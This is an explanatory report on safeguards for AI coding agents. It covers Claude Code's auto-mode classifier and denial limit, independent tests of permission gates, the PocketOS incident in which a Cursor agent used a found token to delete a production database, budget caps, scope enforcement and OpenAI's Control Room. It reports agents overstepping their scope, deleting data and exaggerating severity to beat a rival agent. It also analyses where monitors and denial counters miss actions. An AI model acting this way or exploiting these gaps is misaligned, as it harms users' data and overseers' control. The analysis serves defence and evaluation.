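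Several measurements from 2026 closely fit Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) tested eight model-based classifiers on 20 prompts, giving each classifier every prompt 100 times. On any one prompt, the classifiers' answers varied almost independently, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.15. Across prompts, the correlations reached 0.69, because the same prompts tended to be difficult for different classifiers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern when 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

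Such correlations greatly reduce the value of extra checkers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. An operator who required all nine to approve an action would therefore get much less protection than nine independent checks would give.

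Forecasting errors show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research with different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's scores across 62 tasks, although a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. The contrast with the forecasting result suggests that two models' errors can be nearly independent on one kind of task and closely dependent on another.

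The test format can also make mistakes look shared when they aren't. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for particular answer letters, and it depended on one small model. Multiple-choice results therefore need checks such as moving the correct answer to a different letter.

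These studies mostly test models on exam questions, estimates and forecasts, and many of the models are small or well behind the best of late 2026. They are therefore weak evidence about the conditional miss rate of checks on a coding agent's commands.

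## Claude Code: a learned permission check and its denial limit

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files, runs commands and uses online services to carry out tasks a developer describes. At first, it asked the user to approve most of these actions. Users approved 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time many stopped paying close attention. They could also turn the requests off, which left no check on the agent's actions.

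In March 2026 Anthropic described an alternative called auto mode, in which a second language model decides whether risky actions may run. Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August. Anthropic wanted it to prevent mistakes like those in its internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a shared code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computer cluster. Anthropic calls such agents overeager, meaning they work on the user's task but go beyond what the user authorised.

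### How auto mode decides

Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. Most edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked, because developers can review them with version control software, which records changes to a project. A classifier checks nearly everything else, including web requests, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and changes outside the project.

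The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. The second stage corrects the first stage's false alarms, but it is not a backstop because it never examines actions that the first stage wrongly allowed.

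Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or command output. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve something, and it keeps hostile text in files or web pages from reaching the classifier. It also leaves the classifier with less context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell where the agent got the name. Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs, and found that adding the agent's messages and command output made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

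More than 20 default rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, turning off logging, or a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. A user can authorise many of these actions, but only with a specific request. For example, "clean up my branches" is not supposed to authorise deleting a batch of them. After a block, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, then continues working.

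### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic's March results show how the second stage trades misses for fewer false alarms.

| Test | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

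The second stage reversed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms and about 11% of its correct objections to overeager actions.

The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents about nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused at the time or that someone flagged later. It omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do better or worse on those.

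In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) as permission for a force-push, which the user had not mentioned. It could also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

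Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that the classifier improved on a different test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tried attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%.

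These attacks were designed to be adversarial, so the 7% does not update the 17%, and Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. The August post has no new figure for overeager actions.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file try to redirect the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models already resisted all but 0.09% of attempts without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how many attacks the gate would catch.

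### What the denial limit counts

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for permission. Anthropic calls this limit "the backstop" against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want.

The limit trips based on how many actions the gate blocks, so an action that the gate wrongly approves doesn't count toward it. If an agent makes one dangerous attempt and the gate misses it, the limit misses it too, so the limit's miss rate conditional on a gate miss is 100%. The limit helps only if the agent makes other attempts that the gate blocks.

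A bank card that locks after three wrong PINs uses the same idea. It works because a thief who guesses at random has only a 0.03% chance of finding a four-digit PIN in three tries. A gate that misses 17% of dangerous actions gives an agent much better odds. Suppose an agent makes nothing but dangerous attempts, and the gate has the same chance m of missing each one, regardless of what happened before. The gate blocks the first three with probability (1 − m)³, so the chance that at least one gets through before three straight denials is

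1 − (1 − m)³

With m at 17%, this is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. With m at 7%, it is 20%.

An agent usually does ordinary work between dangerous attempts, and each approved action resets the count of consecutive denials. The limit of 20 denials per session may then be the only one that applies. If the gate misses a fraction m of dangerous attempts, it will on average have let through 20m/(1 − m) of them by the time it has blocked 20.

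| Miss rate (m) | Where the figure comes from | At least one passes before three straight denials | At least one passes before 20 denials in total | Average number that pass before 20 denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | 20% | 77% | 1.5 |
| 9% | Low end of the interval for overeager actions | 25% | 85% | 2.0 |
| 12% | Apollo's attacks, before the improvements | 32% | 92% | 2.7 |
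| 17% | Overeager actions, March 2026 | 43% | 98% | 4.1 |
| 30% | High end of the interval for overeager actions | 66% | 99.9% | 8.6 |

The limit rarely interrupts legitimate work. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 denials. Repeated denials usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation as of November 2026. If so, users will learn that reaching the limit is probably a false alarm, which gives them a reason to approve the next request without much thought. Approving it also turns auto mode back on.

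OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar limit. *Auto-review* calls it a "rejection circuit breaker" and says it interrupts the agent after three consecutive denials or ten among the last 50. The rolling window keeps occasional denials from adding up over a long session and tripping the breaker. But this limit also counts only the reviewer's own verdicts, so it has the same blind spot.

Anthropic has weakened its limit for unattended runs, in which a script starts the agent and no user is there to answer. In March, reaching the limit ended the run. By November, according to the documentation, the action was still blocked but the agent kept working, unless the developer had set up another way to answer permission requests. The gate still checks each attempt, but the counter no longer restricts how many the agent can make. If the gate misses 17% of dangerous attempts and the misses are independent,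 the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 84%.

Other safeguards in Claude Code do not depend on the classifier's judgement. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action does not run. A user can write a deny rule that blocks matching commands in every mode. A separate rule covers commands that would delete critical folders, such as the user's home folder. In a terminal, Claude Code asks the user about such a command and refuses it if nobody answers within two minutes. The documentation warns that this rule can miss some commands and recommends using a sandbox as well, in which the operating system restricts which files a command can change.

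### Why repeated attempts are not independent

The 43% figure depends on the attempts being independent, which is unrealistic because all the attempts in a session follow the same user's messages. If the classifier has treated "clean up the PR" as consent to one destructive command, it may treat it as consent to the next.

If an agent makes only dangerous attempts and the gate independently misses 17% of them, at least one action gets through before three straight denials in about 428 of 1,000 sessions. Every session still reaches three straight denials, after 4.4 attempts on average, and the user then takes over.

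Suppose instead that the classifier misreads the user's consent throughout 170 of the sessions and never in the other 830. It still misses 17% of first attempts. In the 830 sessions, the limit stops the agent after three denials and nothing harmful happens. In the other 170, every attempt passes, so the counter stays at zero and the limit never acts. The misreading is a common cause of failure in both the classifier and the limit. Harm occurs in fewer sessions, but nothing caps the amount in each of them.

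Real sessions probably fall between these extremes. A denial also changes what the agent does next, because the agent learns the reason and looks for another way to finish the task. OpenAI reports that Codex, in the company's internal use, finds an acceptable solution after a denial in more than half of cases, so later attempts may be less dangerous than the first. Anthropic's miss rates are averages over separate actions and do not measure how the rate changes after one or two denials.

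### The study of 1,053 testers

When the limit trips, a person takes over the permission decisions. Anthropic's August post includes an experiment on how well people make them. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

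The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 13.6% of the commands they should have stopped, but only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed (about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%). If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. People and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, which suggests that some looked harmless to both.

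The testers also grew less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This fatigue does not explain the overlap, because auto mode's block rate did not change with session length. The post does not report how many different commands the researchers used. If most of auto mode's 116 misses came from two or three commands, the 5% figure depends heavily on how people reacted to those few.

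Having the testers check commands after the classifier would have reduced the number of dangerous commands that got through from 116 to 110, but each user would have had to answer every permission request. Adding the classifier after the testers is far more useful, since auto mode blocked 800 of the 910 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, or 88%, almost as high as its overall rate. The experiment is good evidence that people who click through routine requests add very little to a classifier.

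It is much weaker evidence about people who see a request only after the limit has tripped. Such requests are rare and follow a visible series of denials, so users may read them more closely. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be ordinary disagreements about how to do the work, but the higher rate for plans shows that users don't approve everything automatically.

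The testers also had less at stake than real users because they were not working on their own projects. More importantly, the experiment used clearly dangerous commands, whereas auto mode's typical miss in March was about whether the user had consented to an action. A user who asked the agent to clean up a pull request knows whether that included a force-push. Real users could be a much better backstop for this kind of mistake than the testers were, but the experiment did not test this.

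Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions.

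The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

### Independent tests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first outside test of auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 routine maintenance requests that were deliberately vague about their limits, such as one to cancel a user's old computing jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. They decided in advance which targets each request authorised. Of the 253 actions the agent attempted that changed something, 142 were out of scope.

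The classifier examined 91 of the out-of-scope actions and missed 64 (70.3%). The other 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode does not send to the classifier. The test environment kept its job records and data in such files, so these edits could do real damage. Overall, auto mode let through 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions that the classifier examined. The agent safely completed 29.7% of tasks without a gate and only 32.8% with auto mode.

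Ji and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately made the decisions hard by placing permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Still, vague requests are common in practice, and at a miss rate of 70.3% the denial limit offers almost no protection. If the misses were independent, an agent making only dangerous attempts would have a 97% chance of getting one through before three straight denials. Ji and colleagues, however, treated actions within one request as dependent when calculating their intervals.

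*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested other models in the same role, using agents that did penetration testing (looking for security weaknesses in computer systems with the owners' permission). The quickest solution to the agents' tasks broke the user's stated limits. Five professional penetration testers labelled all 4,897 of the agents' actions and judged 7.7% to be out of scope. They were unanimous on 88.1% of the actions and disagreed on the rest.

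Eight models then judged the same actions. When they were given a general policy but not the user's request, half of them caught at most about 0.5% of the violations. When they were also given the request, they caught between 60% and 94%. The same action can be in scope for one user and out of scope for another, so a judge without the request has little basis for identifying violations.

No model matched the experts. The researchers scored each one by its F1, which combines recall R, the share of violations it caught, with precision P, the share of its objections that were correct:

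F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best model, GLM-5.2, caught 86% of violations, and 53% of its objections were correct, which gives an F1 of 0.66. The experts averaged 0.78 when the researchers compared each one with the majority of the others. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 94% of violations when it saw only the policy, the request and the proposed action, but it objected to 19% of all actions, and most of those objections were wrong. At that rate, a gate would reach auto mode's limit of 20 denials after about 106 actions.

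More context did not always help. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model behind auto mode's classifier in March, caught 81% of violations when it saw the user's request and the proposed action, but only 43% when it also saw the agent's earlier actions, as auto mode's classifier does. The instructions and tasks differed from Anthropic's, so auto mode does not necessarily miss 57% of violations. Caldwell and colleagues ran each combination only once, and all the actions came from a single set of security tasks.

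Neither study let the gate check what a command would do. A developer may ask an agent to run "make clean", which normally deletes temporary files. But the command follows instructions stored in the project, so in another project it could delete the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each paired with a safe version that had the same request and command but harmless underlying code. They also used 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, SABER, in which a reasonable request can lead to harm such as a leaked password.

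The researchers ran auto mode with a different agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, and a different classifier model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the results apply to auto mode's design more than to the product that Anthropic's customers use. They also tested their own gate, Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project without network access and records the effects. A model then reads a short report of those effects and decides whether to keep or undo the changes.

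| Gate | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous paired tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, replacing auto mode's classifier | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper, in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The 95% confidence intervals for auto mode were 12.2% to 18.0% on SABER and 53.1% to 71.5% on the paired tasks. Auto mode's benefit in this test is uncertain because both intervals overlap with those for no gate, and the runs without a gate used different software around the agent. The comparison with Caper is more reliable in the third row, where both gates ran inside Claude Code with the same agent and judging model.

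Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in 3.9% of the safe twins, so it did not distinguish between them. A stricter judge would not have solved this. When the researchers gave Caper's model the full conversation without a report of the effects, harm on the dangerous tasks fell to 17.6%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to reach a decision, about as long as the same model took without the report, and the isolated run added about half a second to each approved command. Caper depends on being able to undo what the command did, but Wu and colleagues note that a rollback restores only the isolated copy. It cannot retrieve data that has already been sent out or restore a database that the command deleted on another company's servers.

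## PocketOS: a database deleted in one call, and the time a stop needs

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicle records. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a cloud hosting company, so it could not reverse the deletion itself. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day. Railway later confirmed the main events but described its own safeguards differently.

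### One call in nine seconds

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes away from live data. Some login credentials did not match, and the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage on Railway.

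To do that, it needed an API token, a password-like code that lets a program send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one deletion command, and Railway's software carried it out without requiring confirmation. Nine seconds later, the live data was gone. The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

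The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Railway had recovered it by Monday 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

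Railway's published response, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, although nobody had told it to delete a database. The nine-second figure comes from Crane, whose post was also the basis for the first press coverage, such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026).

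Crane says that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens for a single workspace or project, but admits that the setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Crane also believed that the deletion had destroyed the backups, but Abdelwahab says it made them look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who have not set up backups.

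When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. It also quoted a rule from its instructions against running destructive commands the user had not requested. The reply, which Crane called a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible account of a mistake from the conversation, whether or not that account matches what led to the action. The rule the agent quoted mentioned only git commands, which manage versions of code, so read literally it did not cover a cloud volume. Crane adds that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, but they did not stop the deletion.

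### Seven candidate backstops

The gate consisted of written instructions to the agent, Cursor's guardrails and Railway's check that the token was valid, and none of them stopped the deletion. The table shows what seven possible backstops would have done next.

| Backstop | What it checks or does | Effect on the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Call rate limit | Counts calls per minute or per day | None, because the agent needed only one call |
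| Spending cap | Adds up the cost of running the agent | None, because one short command costs almost nothing |
| Loop detector | Looks for repeated actions or failures | None, because the command worked the first time |
| Narrow token | Restricts what the token can change | Blocks the call if the token excludes production or deletion |
| Confirmation step | Asks for approval before deleting | Blocks the call only if a person reads the request and refuses |
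| Separate backups | Keep copies somewhere else | The deletion goes ahead, but PocketOS loses only data newer than the last copy |
| Delayed deletion | Waits 48 hours before erasing anything | PocketOS can restore the volume during that time |

The first three each count something, and the deletion barely raised any of the counts. Lower thresholds would not have helped, because any limit above zero allows one call, and a limit of zero bans deletion entirely, even though people sometimes need to delete things.

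Limiting the token to one environment might not have protected the database. Abdelwahab says that Railway's project tokens can be limited this way, so a staging token could not have touched production. But Crane had created this token to manage domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, the token needed access to production, so it also had to exclude deletion to protect the database. Crane asks for tokens that customers can restrict by operation as well as by environment.

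Confirmation has to come from someone other than the agent. An agent that can send a deletion command can also type "DELETE" at a prompt, so Crane suggests approval by text message or email. Even then, a person may approve without thinking, as most testers did in Anthropic's study of permission requests.

People can also confirm a mistake in good faith. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer had two volumes attached to one database and deleted the wrong one while trying to resolve the conflict, according to a request for help titled *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). The customer would probably have answered yes to "are you sure?", because they did want to delete a volume.

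Separate backups do not stop a deletion, but they limit the permanent loss to whatever has changed since the last copy. With a separate nightly backup, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings. Backups stored in the same volume as the data don't help, because one command can delete both. PocketOS eventually recovered its data from Railway's copies at another site, but for about three days its customers had to work without months of records.

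### How a 48-hour delay limits the damage

Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their services, already had a safeguard that kept deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours. Deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. Railway's staff knew about the difference, and one employee told the customer who had deleted the wrong volume on 13 April that the API "bypasses this safeguard". After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions and delayed the deletion of backups.

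When a deletion request arrives, Railway's software schedules the deletion for a later time, as Abdelwahab shows in simplified code. Until then, the customer can undo the request. In May, a user who had accidentally deleted a database volume received an automated reply about a restoration link, valid for 48 hours, that Railway had already emailed (shawn-gay, 2026, *Postgres DB Recovery*).

The software treats an agent's mistake, a person's mistake and a routine clean-up the same way, so it does not have to work out whether a deletion is sensible, who sent it or why. In the harm bound, the delay reduces h, the worst harm one action can do, from permanent loss to an outage that lasts until someone restores the volume. The number of calls then matters much less. If an agent deletes 50 volumes in a minute, all 50 remain recoverable. If deletion were immediate, an agent limited to one deletion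 a day could still permanently destroy a volume.

The drawbacks are modest. Railway stores unwanted data for two more days, and a customer who needs to erase something immediately has to wait. Abdelwahab describes the general principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

The delay works only if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the loss of a rarely used archive might go unnoticed for weeks. Even 48 hours can be too short. The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a company that closed for the weekend would have returned on Monday to find its volume permanently deleted.

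It also has to cover every route to the same harm. Someone can leave a volume in place and erase everything inside it with a database command. A customer who did this by accident posted in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asking Railway for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The reply was that the two cases were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted the volume through Railway's own system, where Railway has safeguards. Railway also now offers agents a more restricted connection, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent that finds a more powerful token elsewhere on the machine can bypass this connection, so Abdelwahab's claim that it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is true at most of the connection itself.

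### What budgets catch

Limits that count calls or money are much better suited to harm that builds up gradually. Runaway spending is the clearest example. Each time an agent calls a language model, it usually sends the conversation so far, including the results of earlier tool calls, and the provider charges for all of it again. If the first prompt has P tokens (the pieces of text that providers bill for) and each tool result adds L more, the total input over N calls is

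N × P + L × N(N − 1)/2

With P at 500 and L at 1,000, ten calls use 50,000 tokens and twenty use 200,000, so doubling the number of calls quadruples token use.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied how a malicious tool could exploit this by returning long results that keep the agent working. Of the 69 such sessions they could price, 51 cost more than $0.10 and the most expensive cost $3.40. None of the nine ordinary sessions cost more than $0.025.

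Their defence limited the size of the prompt, its growth, the number of tool calls and total spending. When they replayed recordings of 41 attacks, the limits stopped every one at each of three settings. Recorded attacks cannot adapt to a defence, so the researchers also designed seven sequences around the thresholds, and the limits stopped these too.

Like other cost caps, the spending limit could not prevent the call that crossed it. In the constructed sequences, the highest total was $0.105 against a limit of $0.10. With the growth check turned off, one sequence reached $0.127. These overshoots were small because each call was cheap. If one call could cost $2, the total could reach nearly $2.10 under the same limit.

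A fixed cap also interrupts legitimate work. In a test of 24 long tasks with Mistral Small 4, agents completed 13 under a $0.10 cap and 22 when the software released more money after checking that the agent had made progress. This result comes from only one model, and an agent or malicious tool that can fake progress can also obtain more money.

The change budgets and circuit breakers in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* would soon stop an agent that keeps restarting the same broken component in a Kubernetes cluster. The breaker that trips when changes bring no improvement might also have tripped after the PocketOS deletion if the credential problem had remained, but the data would already have been gone.

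### Enforcing scope outside the model

The instructions to PocketOS's agent could work only if the agent followed them. Software outside the model can instead block any action on something the agent has not been assigned. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tested how much such blocking helps in a simulated queue of security incidents.

Two agents running the same model each had one incident to resolve before a deadline, and both needed a shared slot that went to the more severe incident first. Both had enough time to finish. The platform let either agent change either incident, but each agent's written assignment covered only its own. Each agent also had a reason to interfere with the other, because its reward depended on doing better than the other agent.

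Kanchi compared three arrangements: no enforcement, a fixed rule that refused any action on the other agent's incident, and a second model that judged each action. The table shows how many of 40 runs included an out-of-scope action and how many ended with the other agent missing its deadline.

| Model | No enforcement | Fixed rule | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 3 out of scope, 0 missed deadlines | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
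| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 out of scope, 15 missed deadlines | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 out of scope, 14 missed deadlines | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The fixed rule's zeros for out-of-scope actions are unsurprising, because it refused exactly the actions that Kanchi counted. The fall in missed deadlines is better evidence that enforcement helped. Enforcement also added little overhead, since the fixed rule needed no extra model calls and the judge typically took less than a second per decision.

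An agent caused the one remaining missed deadline by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which moved it ahead of the other agent. Neither form of enforcement prevented this because the agent was assigned that incident and could change it. Agents also exaggerated severity in a few other runs, but without making the other agent late.

Kanchi concludes that guaranteeing an agent stays within its scope is different from guaranteeing it does no harm. Suppose PocketOS had assigned its agent to maintain the production database, and the agent had deleted the volume while trying to free space. A rule that checked only whether the agent was allowed to work on that database would have permitted the deletion. A rule against deletion would have blocked it, but the agent could still have damaged the data by entering wrong values.

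Some newer models may need less enforcement. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 took no out-of-scope actions in 100 runs of Kanchi's earlier tests, although older models also stayed within scope under some of the same conditions. When the two newer models refused, they mostly gave reasons of harm and fairness, and only about 28% of the refusals mentioned ownership or scope. A model that avoids obvious harm might therefore still exceed its assignment when an action looks harmless, as a staging deletion apparently did to PocketOS's agent. Kanchi's tests were also simpler than most workplaces, with only two agents and clear written assignments.

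### Detection, decision and enforcement

The time needed to stop a system, T in the harm bound, consists of detection (noticing the problem), decision (ordering a stop) and enforcement (carrying it out). PocketOS's founder raised the alarm within ten minutes, which is quick for a small company, but the deletion had taken nine seconds.

OpenAI's Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026, is designed to make enforcement faster. It covers the company's research jobs, such as training experiments and evaluations, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

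Each job registers with Control Room and receives an ID, which it must include in every request to a model. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room before answering. To stop a job, a person or monitoring system marks the job's ID as stopped in Control Room, and the engine refuses the next request it checks from that job. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), the job's own code keeps running but gets no more output from the model. A script that the model has already started could still finish.

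The stop does not depend on the job's own code. OpenAI's researchers write and frequently change that code, so a safeguard inside it could easily disappear. According to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, the inference engines are a better place for the check because their code has fewer and more uniform paths. To handle the number of requests, the system temporarily stores earlier authorisations, so a stopped job can continue for up to 35 seconds until its stored authorisation runs out. OpenAI is working to reduce this delay to zero.

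Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the engines refuse all requests that depend on it until service returns. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that this rule covers all research jobs on frontier models, OpenAI's most advanced, and that the company is extending it to others. A breakdown can therefore halt a lot of legitimate research, but disabling Control Room does not free a job from its control. The models OpenAI's customers use run on separate infrastructure with its own shutdown procedures.

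The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. If detection takes 15 minutes and the decision another 15, enforcement accounts for less than 2% of the total, so even an instant stop would save almost no time. In September 2026, an OpenAI monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes after a research model's out-of-scope action and a reviewer responded three minutes later, but the automatic stop did not act and people ended the run only after about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* and NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

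A monitor that can stop a job automatically removes the wait for a human decision, but its false alarms interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's monitors can raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the apparent risk. The company has not published how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms, so outsiders cannot judge whether it balances speed against false alarms well.

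Even an immediate decision to stop an agent may come too late to prevent the damage from a single destructive command. If a stop can take 35 seconds to work, one ordered the moment PocketOS's agent sent its command could have taken effect 26 seconds after the data was deleted.

### Kill-switch bills in the US Congress

In July 2026, Democratic Representative Ted Lieu and Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button" to shut down AI systems.

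Such a requirement mainly concerns enforcement. Someone still has to notice the problem and decide to act, and it may be unclear who. When a company uses software with an AI model built into it, either the software's supplier or the company's technology chief might have the authority to shut it down. Whoever is in charge may also hesitate because stopping a widely used model could disrupt essential services that depend on it. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch would be nearly impossible to build today because people use so many different models and agents. He recommends that each organisation control its own agents and defend itself against everyone else's.

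Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests credentials that expire after a set time, so that agents cannot keep running indefinitely. These credentials stop working without anyone having to receive an alert or make a decision. The token that PocketOS's agent found was long-lived. If it had expired once Crane finished the domain work, Railway would have rejected the deletion command.
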